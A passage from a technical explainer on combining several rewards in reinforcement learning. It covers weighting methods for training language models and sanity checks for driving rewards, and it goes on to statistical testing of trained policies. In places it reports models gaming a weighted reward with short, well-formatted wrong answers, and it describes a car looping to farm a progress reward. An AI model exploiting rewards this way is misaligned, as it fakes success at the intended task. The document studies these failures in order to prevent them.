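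Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a model that can give only two answers. Suppose one is correct but long and badly formatted, with profile (1, 0, 0) and sum 1, and the other is wrong but short and well formatted, with profile (0, 1, 1) and sum 2. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time and η is 0.5, each step multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

| Steps | Accuracy | Average sum | Covariance of accuracy with the sum |
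|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 1.622 | −0.235 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 1.731 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 1.924 | −0.070 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 1.993 | −0.007 |

For the first step, the law predicts a change in accuracy of 0.5 × (−0.25) = −0.125, and the actual change is −0.122. Accuracy would rise in this step only if its weight were above 2, the combined weight of the other two rewards.

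The law is only local, as adding a third possible answer shows. Suppose the model also has a 0.1% chance of giving an answer that satisfies all three objectives, with profile (1, 1, 1) and a sum of 3. Under the same update, accuracy falls to about 8% by step 6, then recovers and reaches 98% by step 20, because this answer becomes more likely relative to both of the others at every step. But real training uses only sampled answers. At the start, fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples would contain this answer, so the recovery could come very late or not at all.

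### Nine ways of combining the objectives

Lu and Jiang then tested whether replacing the weighted sum with a better rule would prevent the problem. They compared nine existing methods, including the plain weighted sum, a smoothed Chebyshev rule, and a method that adjusts its weights to meet stated limits. Five of the nine combine the rewards.

The other four work with gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the objective fastest. The best-known of these methods, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), looks for a direction that improves every objective at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. A small enough step along this average raises all the objectives, unless the average is zero, in which case no direction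 improves them all.

According to Li and colleagues, MGDA has two drawbacks. It improves all objectives at about the same rate, which slows those that need the most improvement, and the objective with the smallest gradient largely determines the direction of the update. Their own method rescales the gradients first. They tested it by training Mistral-7B on helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict strongly. Training for helpfulness alone lowered the harmlessness score from 1.78 to −11.77. On the same data, MGDA raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.34 and harmlessness to 5.94, while the rescaled version reached 7.48 and 7.92. The method needs a separate gradient for each objective. Storing these for the whole model would have taken too much memory, so the team used only those from the last layer.

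Lu and Jiang's main comparison also used mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The clarity reward checked for a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step working, such as the words "first" and "then". A response counted as concise if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the standard tightened as responses got shorter. Lu and Jiang recorded *interference* when one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range while another improved.

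The researchers tested the nine methods, and one of their own, on three small models. On the two Qwen2.5 models, 18 of the 20 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum showed interference. Most of the other methods improved all three objectives, and one failed to learn. The same difference between models appeared when the researchers used GRPO instead of a simpler algorithm.

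MGDA did well on Mistral, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base its accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest drop of any method. Its guarantee covers only very small steps with exact gradients, whereas training estimates gradients from samples. On the same model, the smoothed Chebyshev rule and the method with stated limits ended with the highest accuracy, about 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's method.

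The problem also occurred in two larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral 8B. But on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 in one test and from 0.49 to 0.95 in another.

To check that training on several objectives was responsible, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. Its accuracy rose from 0.020 to 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward, but only to 0.359 with all three rewards. Interference therefore reduced this model's gain in accuracy. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, however, ended below its starting accuracy of 0.48 under nearly every method. Training the base model for conciseness alone reduced its responses to about two tokens and its accuracy to zero.

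The covariance law only partly explains these results. In a separate test on following instructions, a helpfulness reward based on word count had a negative covariance with the sum on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness was the objective that failed to improve. But on the mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the sum was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang point out that the law covers only a single step. Another possible reason is that the derivation treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so a habit of short answers learned on easy problems could carry over to hard ones.

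Checking for conflicting gradients would not have given a clear warning either, because the objectives' gradients rarely pointed in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang offer a theoretical analysis to explain the differences between models, in which training can stall when a model assigns very little probability to the best answer. The analysis depends on quantities that are impractical to compute for a large model, so nobody has been able to check it directly.

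### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, *adaptive multi-reward projection* (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It gives a reward more weight if its average is below that of the others, if it varies a lot relative to its own average, or if it has stopped improving. The method scores each condition and multiplies the three scores, so the weights can change a lot. With the paper's default settings and the averages from step 40, accuracy would get about 96% of the total weight, assuming each reward is 0 or 1 and the averages haven't changed recently.

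With AMRP, Qwen3-4B reached an accuracy of 60.72, compared with 37.53 under fixed weights and 55.92 before training. Its format score was 70.19 and its length score 69.34, so the mean of the three was 66.75, well below the 75.35 under fixed weights. On hard problems, the model often reached the token limit before closing its answer block, so it lost both the format and length rewards. On DeepSeekMath, AMRP raised accuracy from 15.87 to 18.60 with almost no loss on the other objectives.

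Yuan and colleagues describe the shortcut as a local optimum, where training gets stuck although better answers exist. Their AIME results suggest a simpler explanation for the hardest problems. The model with fixed weights scored 0.068 + 0.934 + 0.934 = 1.94 points per answer, while the AMRP model scored 0.320 + 0.427 + 0.418 = 1.16. Short wrong answers therefore scored higher under the equal-weight sum than long attempts that often ran out of room. Solving the problems within the limit might score higher still, but of these two policies, training with fixed weights produced the one with the higher sum.

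Across all three test sets, the AMRP model would have the higher total only if accuracy had more than about 2.1 times the weight of each other reward. The team tried a fixed ratio of 2:1:1, and accuracy reached 45.92, still below its level before training. They didn't try a heavier fixed weight, so it is unclear how much of AMRP's advantage comes from adapting the weights and how much from giving accuracy more weight.

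The gain over the untrained model is less certain than the gain over fixed weights. The main results come from single runs, and 60.72 was the highest accuracy among 12 settings the team tried on the same test problems. Two of those settings scored below the untrained model. AIME makes up a third of the average but has only 30 distinct problems, so one problem changes the average by about 1.1 points.

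Lu and Jiang's method, *COVER*, uses the covariance law to decide when to change a weight. During training, it tracks a running average of the covariance between each objective's reward and a quantity close to the advantage. If an objective's average falls below its target, COVER raises that objective's weight. If every average is at or above its target, the weights stay the same.

An accuracy target of 0.40 gave the best result on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. Final accuracy averaged 0.435 over three runs, compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum, and accuracy fell by 0.101 from its peak instead of 0.149. Responses were less concise, with a conciseness score of 0.859 instead of 0.959 and an average length of 189 tokens instead of 116. Targets of 0.15 or lower made no clear difference.

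The covariance normally stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, so a target of 0.40 was unreachable. COVER therefore raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total, acting more like a schedule that steadily increases one weight than like a safety floor. The designer also has to choose the target, and the best value depends on the model. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, only a target of 0.10 reliably helped.

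COVER worked best against gradual declines. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER instead of 0.141, again with some loss of conciseness. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank to about four tokens despite COVER, which raised the weight on coverage too slowly to stop a decline that began within the first ten steps.

### Normalising each reward separately

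GRPO adds the rewards and then compares the sums within the group. Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues published *group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization* (GDPO) in 2026. As Lu and Jiang describe it, GDPO instead computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. The table applies both methods to the four answers from the start of this section, leaving out any final rescaling.

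| Profile | GRPO advantage | Correctness | Format | Length | GDPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | +1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | +0.15 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.15 |
| (0, 1, 1) | +1.41 | −0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +2.15 |
| (0, 0, 0) | −1.41 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 | −2.15 |

The correct answer now scores higher than the one that only has the right format, because fewer answers in the group were correct than had the right format. But the short wrong answer still has by far the largest advantage. GDPO distinguishes more profiles, but it doesn't make correctness more important than the other objectives.

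Normalising each reward separately also changes the effect of the designer's weights, because it removes differences of scale between rewards but enlarges small differences within each one. If three answers have a length reward of 1.00 and one has 0.99, the last gets a length advantage of −1.73, the same as if its reward had been 0. The designer may need to round off differences that don't matter.

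In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, GDPO with fixed equal weights ended with an accuracy of 52.54, compared with 37.53 for GRPO. The mean of its three scores was 74.9, almost the same as GRPO's 75.35. GDPO's accuracy was still below the 55.92 measured before training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that compares answers with a learned estimate instead of a group average, ended at 54.34 with fixed weights, although its format and length scores were much lower. These are again single runs, but they suggest that the choice of algorithm affects how much accuracy falls with a given set of weights.

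Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. The book, which is also the source of the five-term reward in the first section, is one practitioner's unreviewed report.

### Paying secondary rewards only for correct answers

Verma used that reward to train a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The correctness term, F1, measures how closely the answer's words match a reference. The four secondary terms score how the agent searches and whether it uses what it finds.

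By step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had climbed to about 0.50 and roughly 88% of its answers appeared grounded in the documents, but only 19.9% were exactly right. The run collapsed around step 1,302, as responses grew until the software cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run collapsed again around step 1,416, so Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was the cause.

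The remedy was to multiply the secondary terms by a gate that is closed when the answer is wrong:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding bonus − penalties)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. It rises gradually with F1, so an almost correct answer still gets some credit for good searching. The table compares the gated reward with the plain sum for some invented answers.

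| Answer | F1 | Secondary terms in total | Plain sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, well grounded | 0 | +0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong, with wasteful searches | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Half right, well grounded | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Right, with wasteful searches | 1 | −0.3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Right, well grounded | 1 | +0.3 | 1.30 | 1.22 |

With the gate, a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for good searching. But the gate also removes the penalty for wasteful searches when the answer is wrong. That may be acceptable for wasteful searches, but it would be a mistake for a critical preference such as safety, because a wrong answer can also be harmful.

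Gating also fails when the model rarely succeeds. If F1 is near 0 for almost every answer, the secondary terms disappear and the model has little to learn from. For such tasks, Verma recommends training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems.

When Verma dropped the secondary rewards and trained on F1 alone, the agent made many unnecessary searches and training collapsed, so Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Verma's explanation is that a single reward stops providing a signal once the model has learned what it can from it, whereas several different rewards are unlikely to stop doing so at the same time. Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only run did not collapse, so whether training collapses may depend on the task.

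The evidence for the gate is weaker than Verma's account of the collapse suggests. In a direct comparison, the version without a gate did not collapse but did worse than the gated version, and a version with a fixed gate value did worst of all. The tests that removed single terms were unfinished. One ran out of memory, another was on hold and a third had not started.

The final scores are also uncertain. Two evaluations of the same finished agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found out why. This 7.7-point difference is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that first suggested a problem with the reward.

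## Checking the weights before training

A designer can find some faults in a weighted sum of rewards without training a policy. The designer can describe a few possible runs or answers, estimate the separate rewards for each, and check that the weighted totals rank them in the right order.

### Behaviours that everyone ranks the same way

The simplest check is to compare the scores of two behaviours when nobody would dispute which is better. Knox and colleagues did this for the driving papers they had studied closely, using a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. They left out one of the ten papers because a collision appeared impossible in its task. In seven of the other nine, the car that crashed scored higher than the parked car.

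The table shows five of the nine rewards. Those for the crowd and the junction are the two that passed.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
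| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the camera-image task, the car receives a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, ten times a second. At 60 km/h that comes to 600 points a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

The papers often left out speeds and route lengths, so these totals depend on assumptions about them. One of the seven failures also comes from a racing game, where crashes don't injure anyone. For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues print a crash total of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Their later results match the full penalty, so the table uses −2,342.

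A car trained on a reward that fails this test won't necessarily learn to crash, because completing the trip scores highest in every row. The fault matters when safe arrival is uncertain and the alternative is not driving.

The same check works for language models. In the mathematics experiments from the previous section, a correct answer that failed on format and length scored 1, while a wrong answer that satisfied both scored 2. Comparing these two answers would have exposed the problem before training. When every reward is either 0 or 1, a correct answer always outscores a wrong one only if correctness has more weight than all the other rewards combined. The 2:1:1 ratio that the researchers also tried gives these two answers the same score.

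Some wrong orderings of policies come from a reward's formula, so no weight can fix them. Knox and colleagues consider a progress reward equal to the share of the route covered. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway earns 0.5 on average, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would prefer the second service, but the progress reward scores both the same on average, whatever its weight.

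### How much risk the weights accept

A reward can rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still produce a policy that crashes far too often. To find out how much crash risk the reward allows, the designer calculates the *indifference point*, the level of risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total reward.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for each kilometre it drives, loses c points for each collision and earns nothing while parked. If it drives d kilometres per collision, it earns d − c points over that distance, so driving scores higher than staying parked whenever d is greater than c. With c = 100, driving scores higher even if the car has a collision every 101 kilometres. A designer who wants at least 100,000 kilometres between collisions needs a penalty of 100,000, even though a penalty of 100 may look severe next to a reward of 1.

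For rewards with more terms, Knox and colleagues find the probability p of a successful trip that makes the two choices equal:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total for a run. At the junction, −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p), so p is about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving if the car completes just over five turns for every crash. At about 20 metres per turn, that is one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The crowd reward is stricter, with p at about 0.962 and a collision every 1.02 kilometres.

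As a benchmark, Knox and colleagues used estimates of how often American drivers have police-recorded collisions. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the crowd reward, would allow about 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as they estimated for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

The comparison is rough because police records leave out many minor collisions, and the car in the crowd task moves at about walking pace among pedestrians, unlike most cars on American roads. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for these differences.

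The indifference point also depends on settings that designers may not think of as weights, such as the time limit. In the crowd task, the car loses one point per second, and Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car keeps losing points until the limit of 120 seconds. Raising the limit to 240 seconds would lower the parked car's score to −240 and more than double the acceptable collision rate, from one every 1.02 kilometres to one every 0.42.

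A realistic collision penalty can prevent learning. A car that still drives badly may learn to stay still, because moving would earn it less reward, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. The final penalty then reflects the right risk tolerance, even though the earlier ones don't.

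Knox and colleagues also suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving project that had trained on such a reward. Money would give the reward terms a common unit, but a large enough gain on other terms could still outweigh a collision.

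### The other sanity checks

Preference order and risk tolerance are two of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. The other six are:

- **Unsafe shaping.** A reward should measure results, not a particular way of achieving them. Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly broke this rule. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian.
- **Loopholes.** If a policy has a bad habit, the designer can compare the total for a run that includes it with the total for the same run without it. A car might, for example, drive in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.
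- **Missing objectives.** If the reward leaves out passenger comfort, harsh braking costs nothing.
- **Redundant objectives.** A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car, so the total counts it twice.
- **Trial-and-error design.** Weights that a designer tuned to suit one algorithm may not suit another.
- **Incomplete description.** A paper that omits the time limit or the discount factor may reflect a designer who gave them little thought.

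Knox and colleagues treat a failure on the checks for shaping, preference order, risk tolerance or loopholes as a fault in the reward. They treat a failure on any of the other four checks as a warning to look more closely. The loophole check usually starts with a trained policy, because someone has to notice the unwanted behavior first, but comparing reward totals requires no further training.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

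Checking one pair at a time shows whether a reward makes a mistake, but not how closely it follows a person's judgement overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *trajectory alignment coefficient* to measure this. A person ranks several behaviours, the reward ranks the same behaviours by their totals, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

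σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with four driving options. A safe trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. The fourth option is a drive with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this risky drive above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

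Changing the crash score from −50 to −91 would correct the order and raise the coefficient to 1. But a drive with a 9% chance of a crash would still score higher than staying parked, because 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 91 is 0.91 and staying parked scores 0. The only crash risk in the comparisons was 10%, so a coefficient of 1 doesn't show whether the reward ranks a 9% risk correctly.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes neither the ranking of policies nor the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that, in tasks with no fixed end, the coefficient is unchanged by *potential-based shaping*, an extra reward whose total over a run depends only on the starting state. The shaping result holds only if the behaviours in each pair have the same starting state, or the same mix of starting states.

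Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried the coefficient in Hungry Thirsty, the small grid world described earlier. They saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw each reward's coefficient. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. With the coefficient but no chart, their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 7.

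The conditions favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained no human mistakes, and the study did not include the time a real expert would need to produce one. Participants also chose between two finished rewards, which is easier than writing one. The later Lunar Lander study is a more realistic test because practitioners tuned eight weights themselves, but it was just as small.

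The choice of behaviours matters as much as their number. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs closely matched those from 1,200. But Muslimani and colleagues warn that similar runs can hide disagreements elsewhere, and they recommend using runs that differ clearly in kind. Their own runs came from agents partly trained on different rewards, so their check involved some training. Human demonstrations could provide the runs instead.

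### Situations where candidate weights disagree

Many different sets of weights can pass the same comparisons. In the theory behind their later method for learning rewards, Muslimani and colleagues count every reward that agrees with all the preferences as equally good, provided the preferences contain no errors. To narrow the choice, a designer needs new situations in which the remaining candidates lead to different behaviour.

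In the earlier delivery robot example, policies A and B behave alike in quiet corridors, so tests there can't help choose between a distance weight of 0.1 and one of 0.9. In crowded corridors, only B waits for people to pass, so one test there rules out all the weights on one side of the 0.524 threshold, about half the range.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned a similar idea into *inverse reward design* in 2017. Instead of taking the designer's weights as the exact goal, the robot treats them as evidence about it. If the designer chose weights w̃ while looking at environment M, the method assumes:

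P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · R_w(ξ_w̃))

The weights w express what the designer really wants, ξ_w̃ is the behaviour that the chosen weights produce in M, and R_w is the total reward this behaviour earns under w. β describes how careful the designer is. Under the formula, designers are more likely to choose weights that work well in the environments they have looked at. Working backwards from the chosen weights gives a probability for each possible w.

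Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, explain the benefit with a self-driving car whose designer considered only clear weather. The chosen reward may not account for slowing down on wet roads, but many of the goals consistent with that reward would require it. If the car plans cautiously across those possible goals, it slows down in the rain.

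The team's method lets the designer write different weights for each environment. Tuning one set for all of them is frustrating because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. The method treats each set of weights as separate evidence, multiplies the probabilities and plans with the average of the resulting distribution.

Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 online participants in a grid world and 60 who set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over the two studies, separate designs took 51.4% less time than a joint design and had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments. Regret is how far the resulting behaviour's total true reward falls short of the best possible total.

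The software showed these participants the desired path, whereas real designers often have to work out what they want as they go. In further tests in the grid world, the advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five. The time saved was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

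Harder environments can also be more informative. Where only a few sets of weights produced the desired path, participants took longer to find one, but the weights they found worked better in other environments. Success in an environment where many sets work does little to show which one is right.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the software chooses the environments. It keeps a large sample of plausible weights and looks for an environment where the designer's next choice should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. The designer sees what behavior the current weights produce there, revises the weights, and receives another environment.

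They tested it on a simulated car merging into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones, with a reward made of six weighted terms. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution designed rewards over four rounds. The software chose environments by expected information, by a simple measure of difficulty or at random. To judge the results, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules in new environments:

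- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane

The information-based choices led to the fewest violations on average. He and Dragan chart the counts but don't discuss how large the differences were, so the study is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any particular size of improvement.

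The environments may be the more useful result. The difficulty measure favoured scenes with cars and cones close by, and kept proposing similar crowded scenes that earlier revisions had already dealt with. The information-based method found an almost empty road on which the current weights caused a crash. It also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules, which a search for rule violations alone would not have found.

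The method avoids training only because a planner can quickly compute what the car would do under any set of weights. Making each proposal meant comparing 500 sets of weights in 64 environments, or up to 32,000 planning problems, and took about four minutes. He and Dragan say that replacing the planner with ordinary reinforcement learning would be impractical.

### Newer methods

The separate-design study dates from 2018 and the assisted-design study from 2021. More recent work uses language models to write the reward terms and automates more of the checking.

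For example, Ma and colleagues' Gran Turismo system, described earlier, uses the alignment coefficient in each round to keep the five of its ten rewards that agree best with the video model's judgements from earlier rounds. The first round has no earlier judgements to use, and each round adds only ten comparisons, so even the fourth round relies on only 30.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and build the reward without using any runs. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a short list of measurable terms and a plausible range for each. For a pandemic policy, the terms might include the number of critical cases and the severity of the lockdown. The software then invents runs by picking a random total for each term, and presents them in pairs for a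 choice of which is better. The runs in a pair differ in at most two terms, which should make them easier to compare.

One version of the method includes only questions about pairs of runs whose ranking depends on which of the remaining weights are used. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the lists of totals for two invented runs. The software finds the smallest and largest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) among all the weights w that fit the answers so far. If the smallest is negative and the largest is positive, the first run scores higher under some of those weights and the second scores higher under others, so the answer will rule some of them out.

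Suppose each kilometre earns 1 point and the person's earlier answers have shown that the collision penalty should be between 90 and 1,000 points. Driving 500 kilometres with one collision then scores between −500 and 410, and staying parked scores 0, so asking the person to compare the two would narrow the range. If they prefer staying parked, the penalty must be above 500. Driving 50 kilometres with one collision scores between −950 and −40, which is always worse than staying parked, so the software skips that question.

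Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving. Its rewards agreed more closely with a reference reward than the rewards a language model wrote directly. The language model often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the goal than with none. When preferences were generated from the reference reward, the method needed no more answers than one that compared real runs.

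All these preferences came from a formula or a language model, so the results do not show how well people would answer. Many of the invented runs may be physically impossible, and people may find it hard to judge a pandemic from a few totals.

### Omitted objectives

All these checks depend on somebody comparing the right behaviours. Two runs that differ only on an objective the reward omits receive the same total. If a person prefers one of them, the tie lowers the alignment coefficient, from 1 to about 0.91 in a set of six pairs where the reward agrees with the person on the other five. Without that pair, the coefficient would be 1 and the omission would go undetected.

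Searching for disagreement between candidate weights doesn't reveal a missing objective, because every candidate gives that objective a weight of zero. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the person answering can't see what is missing either, because each invented run is only a list of totals for the chosen terms.

He and Dragan's designers watch the car drive, so they have a better chance of noticing a problem that no term measures, such as tailgating when the reward ignores the distance between cars. They can then add a term, and the software can reinterpret the earlier designs with it included. But this only works if the problem occurs in one of the environments they see and they notice it.

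## Finding the failures of a trained policy

After training, a designer can test the policy as well as its reward. The simplest methods only rearrange the results of ordinary test runs, while the most elaborate train a second system to search for the policy's failures.

### A table of objectives by scenario

The first method needs the separate rewards from each test run and a label for the run's scenario. The designer then averages each reward within each scenario. The table shows invented results for a self-driving car on 1,000 trips.

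| Scenario | Trips | On time | Smooth ride | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 700 | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Rain | 250 | 94% | 96% | 99.6% |
| Roadworks | 50 | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| All trips | 1,000 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 99.3% |

A single mean over trips and objectives would be 96.8%. Safe distance has the best figure in the bottom row but the worst in the table. The car came too close to something on seven trips, and six of those trips went through roadworks.

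The number of trips belongs in the table because success rates from small groups are uncertain. With 44 successes in 50 trips, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 76% to 94%.

The table doesn't show whether the same trips failed on several objectives. In the roadworks, the car was late four times and too close six times, so anywhere from six to ten trips could have failed. A count of the trips that failed on both would give the exact number.

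The table also misses any scenario that nobody labelled. If the car is unsafe only in roadworks at night, the 88% averages those night trips with safer daytime ones. Finer labels would help, but they leave fewer trips in each scenario. Three conditions with four values each make 64 scenarios, with about 16 trips per scenario.

### Worst scenarios and worst runs

To compare policies on a critical preference, the designer can take the lowest figure in its column instead of the mean. This *worst-scenario score* is 88% for safe distance. The score is sensitive to chance, especially when there are many scenarios, so a policy can look worse just because the designer tested it in more of them. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of 20 scenarios, and the designer runs each one 50 times. There is about a 70% chance that at least one scenario will show a success rate of 82% or lower.

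A tail measure groups runs by how badly they went, so it needs no scenario labels. The best known is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. For a continuous quantity X where low values are bad, the definition is:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ q_α]

Here q_α is the value that X falls below with probability α. With 100 runs and α = 5%, CVaR is the mean of the five lowest results. The next table compares two invented policies by how close the car came to another vehicle on each run.

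| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 100 runs | 2.10 m | 2.00 m |
| Five lowest distances | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 m | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 m |
| Fifth-lowest distance | 0.8 m | 0.8 m |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.40 m | 0.72 m |

Policy C has the better mean, and the two policies tie on the fifth-lowest distance. Only CVaR shows that C's worst runs are much closer to a collision.

The designer should compute CVaR for each objective separately, because the worst 5% of runs by weighted total may just be the late ones. CVaR also adds little when a reward is only pass or fail. If the failure rate f is below α, CVaR is 1 − f/α, which only rescales the failure rate. For example, the car's 0.7% failure rate on distance becomes 1 − 0.007/0.05 = 0.86.

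CVaR is still an average. With 10,000 runs, the worst 5% is 500 runs, and one serious collision among 499 near misses hardly changes the result. For a critical preference, the designer also needs to look at the single worst run.

### How many runs a rare scenario needs

A test without failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

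(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

After 1,000 ordinary runs without a failure, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%. But if a scenario makes up 5% of runs, only about 50 of the 1,000 include it, and the upper bound for that scenario is 6%. A car that fails on 6% of its trips through roadworks would have almost a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a failure.

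| Failure-free runs in the scenario | Upper bound on its failure rate | Ordinary runs needed if it makes up 5% | Ordinary runs needed if it makes up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 | 300,000 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 relevant runs.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the policy will encounter in use. Three thousand trips past the same roadworks, with slightly different starting positions, provide much less evidence than trips past 3,000 different roadworks.

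### Targeted sampling

If the designer can create a scenario on purpose, testing it directly takes 3,000 runs instead of 60,000. The mix of tests no longer matches ordinary use, so a plain average would give the wrong overall failure rate. The designer can correct this by weighting each run by its scenario's frequency in ordinary use divided by that scenario's frequency in the tests.

Suppose half of 1,000 test trips go through roadworks instead of the usual 5%. Each roadworks trip then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each other trip has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the car fails on 60 roadworks trips and one other trip, the estimated overall rate is:

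(60 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 0.79%

The unweighted rate would be 6.1%. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general version, which draws samples from a distribution where the event is common and then weights them to estimate its probability under the original distribution.

Targeted sampling helps only with scenarios that the designer already suspects. The designer also has to know how often those scenarios occur, because an error in the 5% figure carries over to the estimate.

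### False alarms

Checking more scenarios produces more false alarms. Suppose a designer checks three objectives in each of 20 scenarios, and each check has a 5% chance of signalling a problem that isn't there. Even with a faultless policy, the 60 checks will produce three false alarms on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 95%.

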